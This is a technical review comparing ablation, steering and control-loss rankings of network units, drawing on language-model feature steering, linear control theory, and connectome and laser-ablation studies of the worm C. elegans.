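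Sharing a signal among several units also weakens the effect of ablating one of them, but not of steering it. If five features each contribute 2 to a signal of 10, ablating one removes a fifth of the signal, but adding 10 to any one of them doubles it. *Many Are My Names* uses steering rather than ablation partly for this reason. The model it studies also picks up the same information at several positions in the text, so a behaviour removed at one position can return through another, and ablation understates what a feature does. The paper acknowledges that steering takes the model outside its normal range of activity. Steering can therefore overstate a feature's role in ordinary operation.

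Sun, Zhao and Zhou show that the product formula extends to groups of units with only one change, which is to replace the single self-response with a table of the members' responses to themselves and to one another. Other things being equal, the more strongly the members of a group connect to one another, the smaller the effect of removing them together, because many walks pass through more than one member and are lost only once. The best pair to remove therefore may not include the best single unit to remove.

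The top units in a single-unit ranking, by either criterion, are not reliably the best ones to remove together. In the two-group network at *a* = 0.2, total activity is 91.7. Removing the bridge and then the best remaining unit lowers it to 35.0. Ballester and colleagues find that the best pair to remove is one bridge-connected member from each group, which lowers it to 24.4.

### From outputs to performance

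The product formula concerns changes in the output, but researchers often score ablation by loss or accuracy. Multiplying a hidden unit's activity by α has the same effect as multiplying its outgoing weights by α. If training has reached a minimum of the loss, no small change to those weights can lower the loss, so the slope of the loss with respect to α is zero at α = 1. Halving the unit's activity and increasing it by half then raise the loss by approximately equal amounts. Ablation and amplification may still rank units alike by the amount of harm they do, but amplifying the units whose removal does the most harm is not a way to improve the network.

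*Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)* (2026) describes an attempt that fits this pattern. It ablates 300 learned features of a language model one at a time and measures accuracy and calibration error (the gap between a model's confidence and how often it is right). Steering with the 50 to 300 features with the highest ablation impact improved neither measure and often worsened both. With the top 128, accuracy fell by 0.12 percentage points and calibration error rose by 0.14.

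This is only weak evidence that the two criteria conflict. The single-feature ablation effects were negligible, so much of the ablation ranking was probably noise. The argument about α also applies only loosely to these features, because an algorithm extracted them from the model's activity and the model's own training never adjusted them.

### Rerouting and control loss

Control loss depends on whether fewer outputs can move independently after a removal, and not on how large a change the removal causes.

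The transfer matrix, CRB, gives the response of every output to every input. Its rank is the number of outputs that the inputs can guide along independent courses over time. *Functional target controllability of networks* (2019) states that when only the wiring diagram is known, the rank is, for almost all weights, the largest number of paths from inputs to outputs that share no unit. This count is stricter than the one Yan and colleagues used for the worm, because one input can bring two outputs of a chain to any pair of values at a chosen moment but cannot make them follow independent courses.

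Removing a unit subtracts from CRB the product of one column and one row, a matrix of rank at most 1. Removal can therefore lower this count by at most one, however much signal the unit carries. The count falls only if every largest set of separate paths runs through that unit. If one such set avoids it, signals can still travel along those paths, and the control loss is zero.

Suppose the first of two inputs reaches the first output through unit *h* at strength 0.99 and through unit *k* at strength 0.01. The second input reaches the second output only through unit *m*, at strength 0.001.

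| Unit | Ablation effect | Share of its output lost | Control loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| *h* | 0.99 | 99% | 0 |
| *k* | 0.01 | 1% | 0 |
| *m* | 0.001 | 100% | 1 |

Control loss picks out *m*, a bottleneck that carries almost no signal. It misses *h*, which carries 99% of the signal to the first output, because the weak bypass through *k* counts as a full substitute. An experimenter could restore that output through *k* alone, but only with an input a hundred times larger. An animal or a trained network keeps sending its usual signals, so losing *h* removes nearly all of the signal to that output.

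If removing a unit lowers the rank, the transfer matrix must have changed, so the unit has an ablation effect on at least one input. Units with control loss should therefore show up in an ablation experiment that is sensitive enough and uses the right inputs, but they need not be high in the ablation ranking. A unit with a large ablation effect need not have any control loss. Scoring ablation by the share of each output lost brings the two criteria closer, since *m* then comes first, though *h* is only one point behind. The criteria agree best in sparse networks with few bypasses.

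### The conditions side by side

Comparing ablation with steering also requires the same inputs and outputs for both, and inputs that vary at different speeds can easily spoil the comparison. Suppose two units receive the same input at strength 1. The slow unit's activity decays at a rate of 0.1 per second and feeds the output at strength 0.5, while the fast unit's decays at 1 per second and feeds it at strength 1. Under constant input, the slow unit contributes 5 to the output and the fast one 1. When the input oscillates about 1.6 times a second, the slow unit contributes an amplitude of 0.05 and the fast one 0.10. Ablation during a rapidly changing task would therefore rank the fast unit first, while steering with a steady signal would rank the slow one first. The two criteria agree whenever the inputs vary at the same speed.

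The choice of outputs matters as much. For example, a brain region can have high average controllability by driving activity in regions that are not involved in the task.

| Condition for agreement | How the rankings separate when it fails |
|---|---|
| Equal activity levels | Busy units rise in the ablation ranking. Quiet units with strong outgoing connections rise in the steering ranking. |
| Equal self-response | Units in strong feedback loops rank higher by steering than by ablation. |
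| Little redundancy | Backups and shared signals lower the ablation effect but not the steering effect. A bypass of any strength can reduce control loss to zero. |
| Small perturbations | Near saturation, or where the output follows the weakest unit, ablation effects are large and steering effects small. Below a threshold, or where the output follows the strongest unit, the reverse holds. |
| Same inputs and outputs | Units that drive parts of the network irrelevant to the task rank high by steering and low by ablation. Units idle on the tested inputs do too. |
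| Outcome aligned with the task | If steering is scored by change in output and ablation by accuracy, units that shift the output without changing any decision rank high by steering only. |

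## The test in the worm C. elegans

The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and biologists have mapped nearly all the connections between them, so it is well suited to testing whether control loss identifies the neurons that matter. Yan and colleagues deleted neurons from the wiring diagram, one class at a time, and calculated how many muscles the touch receptors could still control independently. They then killed a few of these neurons in living worms with a laser and recorded how the worms moved. They measured controllability only as control loss, not as how far a neuron can drive the rest of the network or how easily a touch can drive the neuron.

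### What the wiring diagram predicts

A gentle touch near the head makes the worm crawl backwards, and one near the tail makes it crawl forwards. The receptors ALML, ALMR and AVM detect the first kind of touch, and PLML and PLMR the second. (A final L or R in these names marks the left or right member of a pair. Motor neurons along the body have numbers that run from head to tail.)

The diagram contains 279 neurons, excluding the 20 in the worm's feeding organ and three that connect to nothing else. It has 2,194 chemical and 1,028 electrical connections between neurons. The 124 motor neurons connect to 95 muscles at 552 junctions.

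The touch receptors can still reach every muscle after any one class of neurons is deleted, so looking for disconnected muscles identifies no critical neurons. Counting the muscles that can be controlled independently is more informative. The intact worm has 89 such muscles, and only nine of the 103 neuron classes lower that number when deleted individually. Seven are the main classes of motor neuron along the body (DA, DB, DD, VA, VB, VD and AS). The eighth is AVA, a pair of interneurons that pass commands to the motor neurons. Biologists had already implicated all eight in movement. The ninth, PDB, is a single motor neuron in the tail that nobody had linked to movement.

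Yan and colleagues then repeated the calculation with the motor neurons as the outputs, because the first version allows motor neurons to take any pattern of activity, including patterns that a living worm may never produce. The second version again identifies AVA and adds the interneuron classes AVB, AVD and PVC, bringing the total to twelve. Earlier ablations had shown that losing these three added classes disrupts forward movement or the response to touch.

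Five motor neurons (VB11, VD13, PDB, VA12 and VD12) carry independent signals from the front touch receptors to seven muscles near the tail. The number of muscles that can be controlled independently is the smaller of these two numbers, five. There can be more independent signals than receptors because, as in the chain described earlier, one input can reach different outputs after different delays. PDB connects to only two of the seven muscles, and signals still reach all seven without it. But only four motor neurons then carry those signals, so only four muscles can be controlled independently.

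The same comparison separates the six DD neurons, which biologists had thought were wired similarly. DD04, DD05 and DD06 belong to a group in which motor neurons are scarce, while the group containing DD01, DD02 and DD03 has more motor neurons than it needs.

| Neuron deleted | Neurons carrying signals | Muscles | Controllable before | Controllable after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDB | 5 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
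| DD04, DD05 or DD06 | 13 | 15 | 13 | 12 |
| DD01, DD02 or DD03 | 27 | 16 | 16 | 16 |

A supplementary table in Towlson and Barabási lists all 20 neurons whose individual deletion reduces the number of controllable muscles. Two are AVAL and AVAR, and the other 18 are motor neurons. Apart from PDB, these motor neurons are the highest-numbered members of their classes: AS08 to AS11, DA07 to DA09, DB05 to DB07, DD04 to DD06, VA12, VB11, VD12 and VD13. By this criterion, the worm's critical neurons are nearly all motor neurons towards the rear, where muscles outnumber the independent signals that reach them.

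These results depend on choosing the muscles or motor neurons as outputs. Towlson and colleagues report that an earlier search for driver nodes among all the worm's neurons gave results that were harder to interpret biologically.

### The laser ablations

Yan and colleagues tested PDB and four of the DD neurons, killing one neuron per worm. They compared these worms with mock-ablated ones while both groups crawled freely on food. Tracking software described each posture using four basic shapes, called eigenworms, which account for 95% of the variation in posture. The first captures large bends of the whole body, and the fourth captures small movements of the head and tail.

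| Neuron killed | Predicted effect? | Ablated worms | Mock-ablated worms | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDB | Yes | 43 | 35 | More deep bends towards the back |
| DD05 | Yes | 48 | 58 | Less tail movement when crawling forwards |
| DD02 | No | 52 | 58 | No significant difference |
| DD04 | Yes | 18 | 23 | Less tail movement when crawling forwards |
| DD03 | No | 21 | 23 | No significant difference |

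The clearest effect of killing PDB was on omega turns, in which the worm bends sharply enough to resemble the letter Ω. Normal worms usually make these turns towards the belly. The mock-ablated worms did so in 81.9% of turns and the worms without PDB in 63.8% (P < 0.0005). A later paper by the same seven researchers, Towlson and colleagues, gives the figures as 86% and 66% without explaining the change. The drop is similar in both papers, at 18 and 20 percentage points, so the discrepancy doesn't affect the conclusion.

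All five neurons behaved as predicted. Chew, Walker and colleagues (2017) published the recordings separately, in *Recordings of Caenorhabditis elegans locomotor behaviour following targeted ablation of single motorneurons*, so other researchers can check whether different measures of movement give the same result.

### How strong the test was

PDB is the best evidence for the method. It has very few synapses, so a ranking by number of connections would probably have missed it, yet removing it had a large effect on turning. PDB resembles the bottleneck unit *m* from the earlier example, which carried little signal but had no substitute. Control loss is meant to find units of this kind.

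However, the prediction was easy to confirm. Control loss gives a number of muscles and a rough location, but not what will go wrong when a neuron dies, so a significant change in almost any aspect of movement would have counted as a success. Tracking software can measure hundreds of such features, according to Towlson and Barabási. For PDB, Yan and colleagues report four measures based on the first eigenworm, with P-values from 0.015 to 0.043, and they used a threshold of 0.05 for each. A standard correction for running four tests divides that threshold by four, giving 0.0125, and none of the results would pass.

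The result for omega turns would pass easily, but its P-value may be too low. It is based on more than 125 observations, which seem to be turns rather than worms, since there were only 43 and 35 worms. Each worm would then have contributed several turns, which are not independent evidence if some worms naturally turn towards the back more often than others.

Four of the eight comparisons in the DD experiments were significant, with P-values of 0.03, 0.029, 0.002 and 0.0008. Only the two smallest would remain significant after correcting for all eight comparisons. Each comparison was between ablated and mock-ablated worms, but the prediction is that killing DD05 has a larger effect than killing DD02. Comparing those two groups directly would have tested this prediction better, because one effect can be significant and the other not even when the two barely differ.

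Part of the DD result also has a simpler explanation. DD04 and DD05 lie further back than DD02 and DD03, and the defect appeared in the tail. A biologist who assumed that motor neurons mainly affect nearby muscles could have predicted this without control theory. She would probably also have expected the loss of a front DD neuron to affect the front of the body, but the experiment found no sign of this. However, the experiment left out DD01, the DD neuron nearest the head, and DD06, the one nearest the tail.

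The null results are less certain than the positive ones because eigenworm measurements can miss serious defects. Towlson and colleagues give the example of the mutant *unc-2*, in which every neuron transmits poorly. These worms move very abnormally, but their eigenworm measurements usually overlap with those of normal worms. DD02 and DD03 may therefore affect movement in ways the experiment could not detect.

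The larger gap concerns neurons that the method may miss. It predicts no effect for 259 of the 279 neurons, and the experiment ablated only two of these, far too few to estimate how often such predictions are wrong. Some certainly are. Towlson and colleagues acknowledge that the neuron classes SMB and RIV have clear ablation effects but are not on the method's list. RIV makes many synapses, all onto belly-side muscles in the head, and losing it disturbs the direction of turns much as losing PDB does.

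RIV may be like unit *h* in the earlier example, which carried 99% of a signal but had no control loss because there was a weak bypass. If other neurons can bring enough independent signals to the same head muscles, deleting RIV leaves the number of controllable muscles unchanged. The worm would still turn differently if those neurons didn't normally supply the signals that RIV does. A researcher therefore could not rely on control loss to find every neuron needed for turning.

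Recovering classes already known to matter is weaker evidence than it seems, because seven of the eight are motor neurons that connect directly to muscles, and most biologists would have named them without any calculation. For four of the seven (VA, VB, VD and AS), the summary in Yan and colleagues lists only a "likely" loss of locomotion. The alternative method they discuss, looking for neurons whose removal disconnects muscles, predicts no effect for any class, so it is easy to outperform. A fairer comparison would have been to rank neurons by the number of synapses they make onto muscles. That ranking has no natural cut-off, but one can still compare the top 20.

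Another group's ablations of interneurons fit the prediction for AVA. *Synaptic polarity of the interneuron circuit controlling C. elegans locomotion* (2013) reports 17 types of ablation, each removing one to four classes of neuron. Removing AVA had the largest effect on forward movement, cutting the average time spent moving forwards to about a tenth. AVA is also the only interneuron class whose deletion reduces control of muscles. But its two neurons have more connections than any others in the worm, so ranking neurons by their number of connections would also have put them first.

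Finally, the calculation concerned the response to touch, but the worms in the laser experiment were crawling spontaneously. This difference matters less than it might appear to, because Towlson and Barabási later got the same losses with three other pairs of sensory neurons in place of the touch receptors. They reran the calculation for the pairs and triplets of neurons whose removal they had found to cause an extra loss of control. The bottlenecks seem to lie close to the muscles, where signals from many senses have to pass. Control loss can therefore be used to identify neurons involved in movement generally, but not to determine which behaviour a neuron serves.

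### Errors and choices in the wiring diagram

The diagram combines incomplete images of five worms, including a larva and a male, so some of its connections are probably wrong. Yan and colleagues therefore tested their predictions by deleting weak connections at random, adding new ones or rewiring existing ones. They changed up to 100 connections at a time and repeated each test 200 times. Their predictions for the motor neuron classes and PDB held up well. The prediction for AVA was the least robust, and became less likely to appear as they added or rewired connections. Towlson and colleagues later found that the predictions still held after they deleted 420 weak connections at random.

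This is reassuring about connections between neurons, but Towlson and colleagues point out that most of the predictions come from the pattern of connections between neurons and muscles. The robustness test in the 2017 study did not change those connections. They are also partly guesswork, because nobody had directly mapped which motor neuron reaches which muscle beyond the first 32 muscles in the head. The makers of the diagram assumed a connection wherever a neuron's junctions overlapped a muscle. For neurons they could not trace completely, mostly on the worm's back, they used the average for the neuron's class.

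A small section of the worm's rear was never reconstructed, and nearly all the neurons with control loss are in the rear. If the diagram lacks some connections there, the rear muscles will appear to receive fewer independent signals than they do, and the calculation will find bottlenecks that don't exist. Towlson and colleagues accept that missing data may have made some predictions incomplete or inaccurate.

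Towlson and colleagues also reran the analysis without the electrical connections, which the linear model represents poorly. All the original predictions remained and seven new ones appeared. Removing any of the interneuron classes AVB, PVC and RID now reduces control of muscles, and all three have known roles in locomotion. Removing any of four more classes (AVE, AVJ, DVA and PVR) now reduces control of motor neurons, and two of these have known roles. They argue that this version describes the control of movement better.

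AVJ and PVR are useful new predictions because an ablation could prove them wrong. But the list has grown to 17 of the 103 classes, and a longer list will include more of the important neurons even if the additions are no better than chance. It still omits SMB and RIV.

In 2019 another group published a new diagram, based partly on a re-examination of the original images. It includes electrical connections between neighbouring muscles, which are a serious problem for the method. If signals can pass from muscle to muscle, the calculation treats every muscle as controllable whichever neuron is missing, so no neuron has any control loss. Towlson and Barabási removed these connections because no available method handles electrical coupling properly. That is reasonable, but it makes the predictions depend on a decision about which connections to include.

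They then tried several minimum strengths for the remaining connections.

| Connections kept | Neurons with control loss | Of the original 20 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 15 | 14 |
| At least 3 synapses | 32 | 20 |
| Strictest minimum tried | 24 | 13 |

When every connection is kept, AVAL, AVAR and four belly-side motor neurons drop off the list. DD04, DD05 and DD06 remain at every setting, which supports the prediction that they differ from the front DD neurons. PDB drops out at the strictest setting, perhaps because it has so few synapses. Towlson and Barabási used the three-synapse version for further work because it agreed best with the original predictions, so its recovery of all 20 neurons does not independently confirm them.

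### Pairs and triplets

Towlson and Barabási deleted every possible pair of neurons, and 5,428 of the 38,781 deletions reduced the number of controllable muscles. Nearly all of these 5,428 pairs include at least one of the 20 neurons whose deletion alone reduces control. Another pair is PLML and PLMR, the only two receptors for touch near the tail, so deleting both removes the input. The remaining 57 pairs are the ones mentioned earlier, in which deleting either neuron alone does not reduce control.

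Nine belly-side motor neurons (VA09 to VA11, VB08 to VB10 and VD09 to VD11) account for 36 of the 57 pairs in the table, since deleting any two of them removes control of a muscle. Towlson and Barabási use VA09 and VA10 to explain why. The muscles MVL18 and MVR18 receive connections from these two neurons and two others, and the four probably carry only three independent signals. Deleting either VA09 or VA10 leaves at least two signals, which is enough to control both muscles, but deleting both neurons probably leaves only one.

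Another 17 pairs involve the neurons AVBL and DVB, which are one step further from the muscles. Deleting either of them together with any but one of the nine motor neurons reduces the number of controllable muscles by one, as does deleting AVBL and DVB together. The last four pairs are the three possible pairings of AS07, DA06 and DB04, and the pair PDA and RID.

Among the 3,580,779 triplets, 46 reduce control when deleted, although deleting any single neuron or pair within them does not. Twenty of these come from a group of six motor neurons, including DD01 and DD02, that provide the only connections to four muscles. Deleting any three leaves only three signals for four muscles, so a neuron that is dispensable alone would no longer be dispensable after two others in the group were lost. In a smaller group, four neurons supply two muscles, and deleting any three also reduces control. Another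 triplet includes a neuron of the SMB class, which the single deletions had missed, and deleting all three neurons cuts a muscle off completely. The other 21 triplets mostly combine AVBR, a motor neuron (DA06 or DB04) and one of ten other neurons.

Towlson and Barabási checked these predictions on the three-synapse version of the newer diagram. They found that 53 of the 57 pairs still reduced control, and took this as a sign of robustness. But in this version, 12 neurons newly reduce control when deleted alone. They include all nine belly-side motor neurons and PDA, and 53 of the pairs contain at least one of these ten. Deleting a second neuron can never restore control in this calculation, so those 53 pairs had to reduce it.

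The other four pairs contain no such neuron, and removing both neurons did not reduce control. So in the newer diagram, none of the 57 pairs reduces control only when both of its neurons are lost. Both diagrams show that these parts of the worm have little spare capacity, but they differ on whether losing one neuron or two exhausts it. Only 17 of the 46 triplets still reduced control when removed.

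Real ablations show that worms have this kind of redundancy. Towlson and Barabási cite work from 1985 in which killing both the AVA and AVD classes left worms unable to move backwards, while killing either class alone did not. That experiment removed four neurons, so it does not test the predicted pairs or triplets. Towlson and Barabási offer their results as predictions for others to test, and consider 27 of the pairs suitable because those pairs lie in well-mapped regions.

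Such a test would need worms missing each neuron alone as well as worms missing both, because the prediction is that only losing both matters. It would also need mock-ablated worms for each combination of genetic markers. Ablation is probably precise enough for this. *Excitatory motor neurons are local oscillators for backward locomotion* (2018) describes infrared pulses that killed the rearmost motor neurons, from VA12 to DA9, without ever affecting VA11, the nearest neuron outside the target.

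### Other rankings of the same neurons

Other researchers have ranked the worm's neurons by simulated removal, using measures unrelated to control. In *Vulnerability-Based Critical Neurons, Synapses, and Pathways in the Caenorhabditis elegans Connectome*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2016) deleted each of the 279 neurons and recalculated three properties of the wiring diagram. These were clustering (how often a neuron's neighbours connect to each other), efficiency (how short the paths between neurons are) and betweenness (how many shortest paths run through the average neuron). They called a neuron critical if deleting it caused a change in at least one property that was more than three standard deviations above the average change.

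Twelve neurons qualified: AQR, AVAL, AVAR, AVER, AVHL, DA01, DVA, DVC, PVCL, PVCR, PVPR and VD01. Nine are interneurons, whereas 18 of the 20 neurons with control loss are motor neurons. Only AVAL and AVAR appear on both lists. If the lists were unrelated, they would still share two or more neurons about one time in five.

In *Flow-Based Network Analysis of the Caenorhabditis elegans Connectome*, Bacik, Schaub and colleagues (2016) modelled signals as a flow that spreads along the connections between neurons. The flow lingers in certain groups of neurons before moving on, and these groups describe how the network channels its signals. They deleted each neuron and measured whether the groups became more or less distinct, and whether their membership changed. Seven neurons had a major effect on how distinct the groups were: PVCR, DD03, AVKL, VD02, AIBL, VB08 and DVC. For changes in membership,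 they singled out DD02, DD03, VD01, VD02, SMDDR, RMDVL, AVAL and AVAR.

| Ranking | Neurons named | Shared with the 20 | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | 12 | 2 | 0.9 |
| Bacik and colleagues, distinctness of groups | 7 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Bacik and colleagues, both measures | 13 | 2 | 0.9 |

These two rankings agree with each other much more than either agrees with control loss. They share five neurons (AVAL, AVAR, PVCR, DVC and VD01), compared with about 0.6 expected by chance, probably because both measures favour well-connected neurons in the middle of the network. Six of Kim and colleagues' twelve neurons are among the ten with the most connections. Control loss instead identifies places near the muscles where connections are scarce. Only AVAL and AVAR, the most connected neurons in the worm, are common to all three approaches, and the control predictions for them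 are the least secure.

The disagreement is smaller for classes of neurons than for single neurons. The twelve critical neurons belong to ten classes, and six of these (AVA, AVE, DA, DVA, PVC and VD) are among the 17 classes found when only chemical connections count. Chance would give between one and two matches. But this comparison is lenient, because DA and VD count as matches although DA01 and VD01 themselves have no control loss. The list of 17 also includes classes that affect control of motor neurons, which brings in well-connected interneurons. How well the criteria agree depends on whether the researcher ranks neurons or classes, and on which outputs she chooses.

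The DD neurons come closest to a direct comparison of the methods. Deleting DD03 disrupted the flow of signals so severely that one of the main groupings disappeared, and deleting DD02 also had a severe effect. Control loss is zero for both neurons, and movement did not change significantly after laser ablation of either. This favours control loss only slightly, because Bacik and colleagues proposed their neurons as candidates for experiments without predicting which movements would change, and the eigenworm measurements could have missed an effect.

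These lists all come from deletions in a wiring diagram, so none ranks neurons by the measured effect of ablation. The five laser ablations are too few for a meaningful rank correlation, and they were chosen because of what control loss predicted for them. A proper comparison would require ablating a random sample of neurons, including many with no control loss, and measuring the same movements after each ablation.

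Lee, Chen and Daniels (2021), in *Discovering sparse control strategies in C. elegans*, take an approach closer to steering. They fitted a statistical model to recordings of 50 neurons at a time in immobilised worms. In the model, they made one neuron copy another's state a small fraction of the time and calculated how much this changed the pattern of synchrony across the whole group. This measures how much a slight change in one neuron can alter collective activity, without removing any neurons.

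A few "pivotal" neurons accounted for most of the sensitivity, but their identities changed when Lee and colleagues chose a different set of 50 neurons, and sometimes when they repeated the calculation for the same set. Lee and colleagues give no fixed list of pivotal neurons, so we cannot count the overlap with another list. When they shuffled the strengths of the interactions among the neurons, sensitivity remained similarly concentrated. The concentration therefore seems to come from the range of interaction strengths rather than the worm's particular wiring. Finding that a few neurons dominate a model does not by itself show that they have a special role in the animal.

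## Whether rankings from wiring hold in nonlinear networks

Driver-node rankings and control loss both come from linear equations, but real neurons have thresholds and saturate. In *Irrelevance of linear controllability to nonlinear dynamical networks*, Jiang and Lai (2019) argue that such rankings are therefore a poor guide to controlling real networks, and they single out the worm study's claim as excessive. They tested their argument on plant-pollinator networks and a yeast gene network, because detailed nonlinear models exist for both.

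### Two rankings of the same pollinators

In the pollination model, every species benefits from its partners, and the benefit levels off as the partners become more common. If the average strength of this benefit falls below a critical value, all the species collapse together. Strengthening the benefit again does not bring them back unless someone keeps one pollinator at a fixed abundance.

Jiang and Lai held each pollinator in turn at an abundance of 1.5, raised the strength of the benefit from zero, and noted the value γᵢ at which the whole network recovered. The nonlinear importance of pollinator *i* is

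(γ_max − γᵢ) / (γ_max − γ_min)

where γ_max and γ_min are the highest and lowest recovery points for any pollinator. The score is 1 for the species whose protection allows the earliest recovery and 0 for the one that allows the latest. This is a steering experiment, since it overwrites one unit's activity and measures the effect on the rest.

The linear ranking uses the same network but ignores the model's equations and treats the network as linear. Each species' score is the share of 1,000 driver sets that include it, drawn at random from the network's smallest driver sets. The score doesn't measure how far a species can drive the network or how much control is lost when that species is removed.

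The two scores were negatively correlated in most of the 43 pollination networks. A few networks had weak positive correlations, and only one had a strong positive correlation. That network has just six pollinators, four of which appear in any driver set. Species with many partners generally had high nonlinear importance and low linear importance. The result was starker in an 81-gene part of the yeast network. Four genes there could not restore the others after a collapse, however active the experimenter kept them, yet such genes appeared in more than 80% of the driver sets.

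### The same reversal in a linear network

This disagreement can arise without nonlinearity. One example is a linear network in which a hub connects to five outer units in both directions, each connection has strength 0.1, and every unit settles at the sum of its inputs.

| Unit | Share of smallest driver sets that include it | Rise in total activity from a signal of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Hub | 0 | 1.58 |
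| Any outer unit | 0.8 | 1.16 |

The five outer units all receive the same signal from the hub, so four of them need signals of their own. The hub never needs its own signal, although a signal applied there has the largest effect. Driver frequency and steering therefore rank the units in opposite orders even in a linear network.

The pollination networks have the same feature on a larger scale, because pollinators connect only to plants. One network from Tenerife has 38 pollinators and 11 plants. The plants can pass on at most 11 independent signals, so at least 27 pollinators must be driver nodes, and the average pollinator appears in at least 71% of the driver sets. Pollinators that all visit the same single plant are like the outer units of the star, which helps explain why poorly connected species score high.

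Jiang and Lai's result is good evidence against using driver frequency to choose where to steer a network, but much weaker evidence against linear control theory as a whole. Average controllability is also a linear measure, and it would rank the hub of the star first. Species with more partners tend to rank higher in Jiang and Lai's nonlinear ranking, so counting partners would find many of the same species.

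Neither of Jiang and Lai's rankings measures the effect of ablation. The species that best revives a collapsed network may not be the one whose loss would most harm a healthy network. Jiang and Lai acknowledge that reviving a network is a special kind of control and that they know of no general method for nonlinear networks to compare with the linear one.

### The worm's muscles as driver nodes

Jiang and Lai also applied the linear ranking to a wiring diagram of the worm with 282 neurons and 97 muscle cells. Controlling this network takes 101 driver nodes, so signals into the worm's 86 sensory neurons alone cannot control every cell, even if each of these neurons receives its own signal. The average muscle cell appeared in 39.9% of the driver sets, compared with 23.0% for the average sensory neuron, 21.1% for the average interneuron and 22.1% for the average motor neuron.

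Jiang and Lai call this result biologically meaningless, because neurons send signals to muscles and not the other way round. But *Comprehensive analysis of the C. elegans connectome reveals novel circuits and functions* (Emmons, 2024) describes the muscles as a source of sensory feedback as well as a place where many signals converge, so the flow is not entirely one-way. The muscle result would be expected even without feedback, because many muscles share a few motor neurons, which cannot control them all independently. It shows that driver frequency does not identify the cells that command movement, which fits Towlson and colleagues' experience with driver-node searches.

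Control loss is a different quantity, calculated with the touch receptors as fixed inputs and the muscles as outputs, so a muscle cannot become a driver node. The calculation also does not involve selecting a driver set, so it does not matter that a network has many equivalent ones.

Jiang and Lai also argue that linear control theory cannot single out any motor neuron. They count between a million and a hundred million routes of up to seven connections from the sensory neurons to each motor neuron, and no motor neuron stands out. But routes that share neurons need not carry independent signals. The prediction for PDB came from a shortage of independent signals near the tail, which counting the routes into PDB would not reveal.

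### Control along a trajectory

Towlson and colleagues respond to the objection that neurons are nonlinear by citing evidence that the worm's neural activity moves between a few stable patterns, such as repeating cycles. The nonlinear network is controllable along such a cycle if its linearisation there is controllable. The weights change from moment to moment along the cycle, but Towlson and colleagues assume that the wiring stays the same, in which case structural controllability still applies. They also cite simulations in which linear predictions agreed with the behaviour of nonlinear models.

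The theorem answers the objection that linear equations can reveal nothing about a nonlinear network. But if the linearised network is not controllable, the nonlinear one may or may not be, and this uncertainty affects the most important predictions. The theorem supports the claim that the worm can control as many muscles without DD02 as with it, but not the claim that losing PDB, DD04 or DD05 reduces control, because in those cases the linear network has lost control of an output. The evidence for that claim comes from the laser ablations instead.

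A nonlinear network can be controlled in ways that its linear version cannot. Suppose unit 1 drives units 2 and 3 in a fork. Unit 2's activity rises at a rate equal to x₁, the activity of unit 1, and unit 3's activity rises at a rate equal to x₁³. The slope of x₁³ is zero at x₁ = 0, so unit 3 receives no input in the linear model around that point. In the nonlinear network, holding x₁ at 1 for one second raises the activity of units 2 and 3 by 1 each. Holding x₁ at 2 for half a second raises unit 2's activity by 1 and unit 3's by 4. Controlling unit 1 alone can therefore change unit 3's final activity without changing unit 2's.

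The example also shows a weakness in the assumption about changing weights. When the network is linearised along a varying signal, unit 3's incoming weight is 3x₁², which keeps changing, while unit 2's stays at 1. The two units no longer move in a fixed proportion, so one signal can control both, although the structural calculation with constant weights finds only one controllable output. Whether the worm gains control this way depends on its muscles. If muscles that share a motor neuron differ only in how strongly they respond to it, they still move in a fixed proportion and the predicted loss of control remains.

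Thresholds can instead reduce control. While a neuron is too far below its threshold to pass on small changes, its connections drop out of the linearised network, so the worm may have less control at that moment than one would predict from the full wiring diagram.

The theorem also applies only to small departures from the chosen cycle. Jiang and Lai's task was to move a network from collapse to recovery, two separate stable states, so local controllability does not identify which species to protect. Killing a neuron is also a large change. *Leveraging network structure in nonlinear control* similarly contrasts the large, nonlinear interventions used in biological experiments with mathematical methods that treat inputs as small disturbances.

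Simulating the nonlinear network directly avoids linearisation. Kashima (2016), in *Noise Response Data Reveal Novel Controllability Gramian for Nonlinear Network Dynamics*, feeds random noise through the inputs many times and records how the units' activities vary together. The resulting matrix equals the ordinary Gramian multiplied by the noise level if the network is linear and starts at rest. It plays the same role in a nonlinear network, where its main directions are those in which the inputs can drive the network furthest with little energy.

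The answer then depends on the strength of the noise, because weak noise moves the network only to states near its undisturbed path. A researcher could repeat the simulation with a unit deleted to get a nonlinear counterpart of control loss, but the ranking might differ between weak and strong inputs. The method also requires a realistic model of the network, whereas structural controllability requires only the wiring.

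### How well wiring predicts measured influence

All these calculations assume that the wiring diagram shows which neurons can influence which. Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, tested this on neurons in the worm's head. They engineered worms whose neurons become active under a focused laser and glow more brightly when active. Every 30 seconds they stimulated one neuron for 0.3 or 0.5 seconds and recorded the others. Each measurement therefore shows how stimulating one neuron affects another through every available route.

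In 113 worms, Randi and colleagues measured 23,433 pairs of neurons, 66% of all possible pairs in the head. In 1,310 pairs, or 6%, the second neuron responded to the first reliably enough to pass a strict statistical test. The true share is probably higher, because the results for many other pairs were inconclusive. Neurons with a direct connection were more likely to influence each other than neurons several steps apart, but a large fraction of directly connected pairs passed a separate test for having no response.

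Signals can also travel by indirect routes, so the researchers simulated the same stimulations in a nonlinear model based on the wiring diagram. They took connection strengths from synapse counts and inferred from gene activity which connections excite and which inhibit. Pairs with large predicted responses tended to have larger measured ones, but R² over all pairs was below zero, so the predictions fitted the measurements worse than giving every pair the average response. Fitting the strengths and signs to the measurements, without allowing new connections, improved the match but left it poor. Unknown strengths and signs are therefore unlikely to explain the whole mismatch, though the model's assumptions about timing and nonlinearity could also be wrong.

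Part of the mismatch comes from signalling outside synapses. Neurons release peptides and other molecules that diffuse to any cell with the right receptors. Randi and colleagues repeated the experiment in 18 mutant worms with a defect in this release. Fewer pairs responded, and the wiring diagram predicted the responses better, though still poorly. Of the 1,310 pairs that responded in normal worms, 53 (4%) passed the test for no response in the mutants. These pairs may communicate only outside synapses, but the screen would miss pairs that also signal through synapses.

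The interneuron RID, for example, has few outgoing connections, all weak, yet stimulating it activated three types of neuron (URX, ADL and AWB) that the model predicted would not respond. Their responses were weak or absent in the mutants. When Towlson and colleagues leave out electrical connections, RID is also one of the classes whose removal is predicted to reduce control of the muscles. That prediction relies on RID's synapses, which may carry only a small part of its influence.

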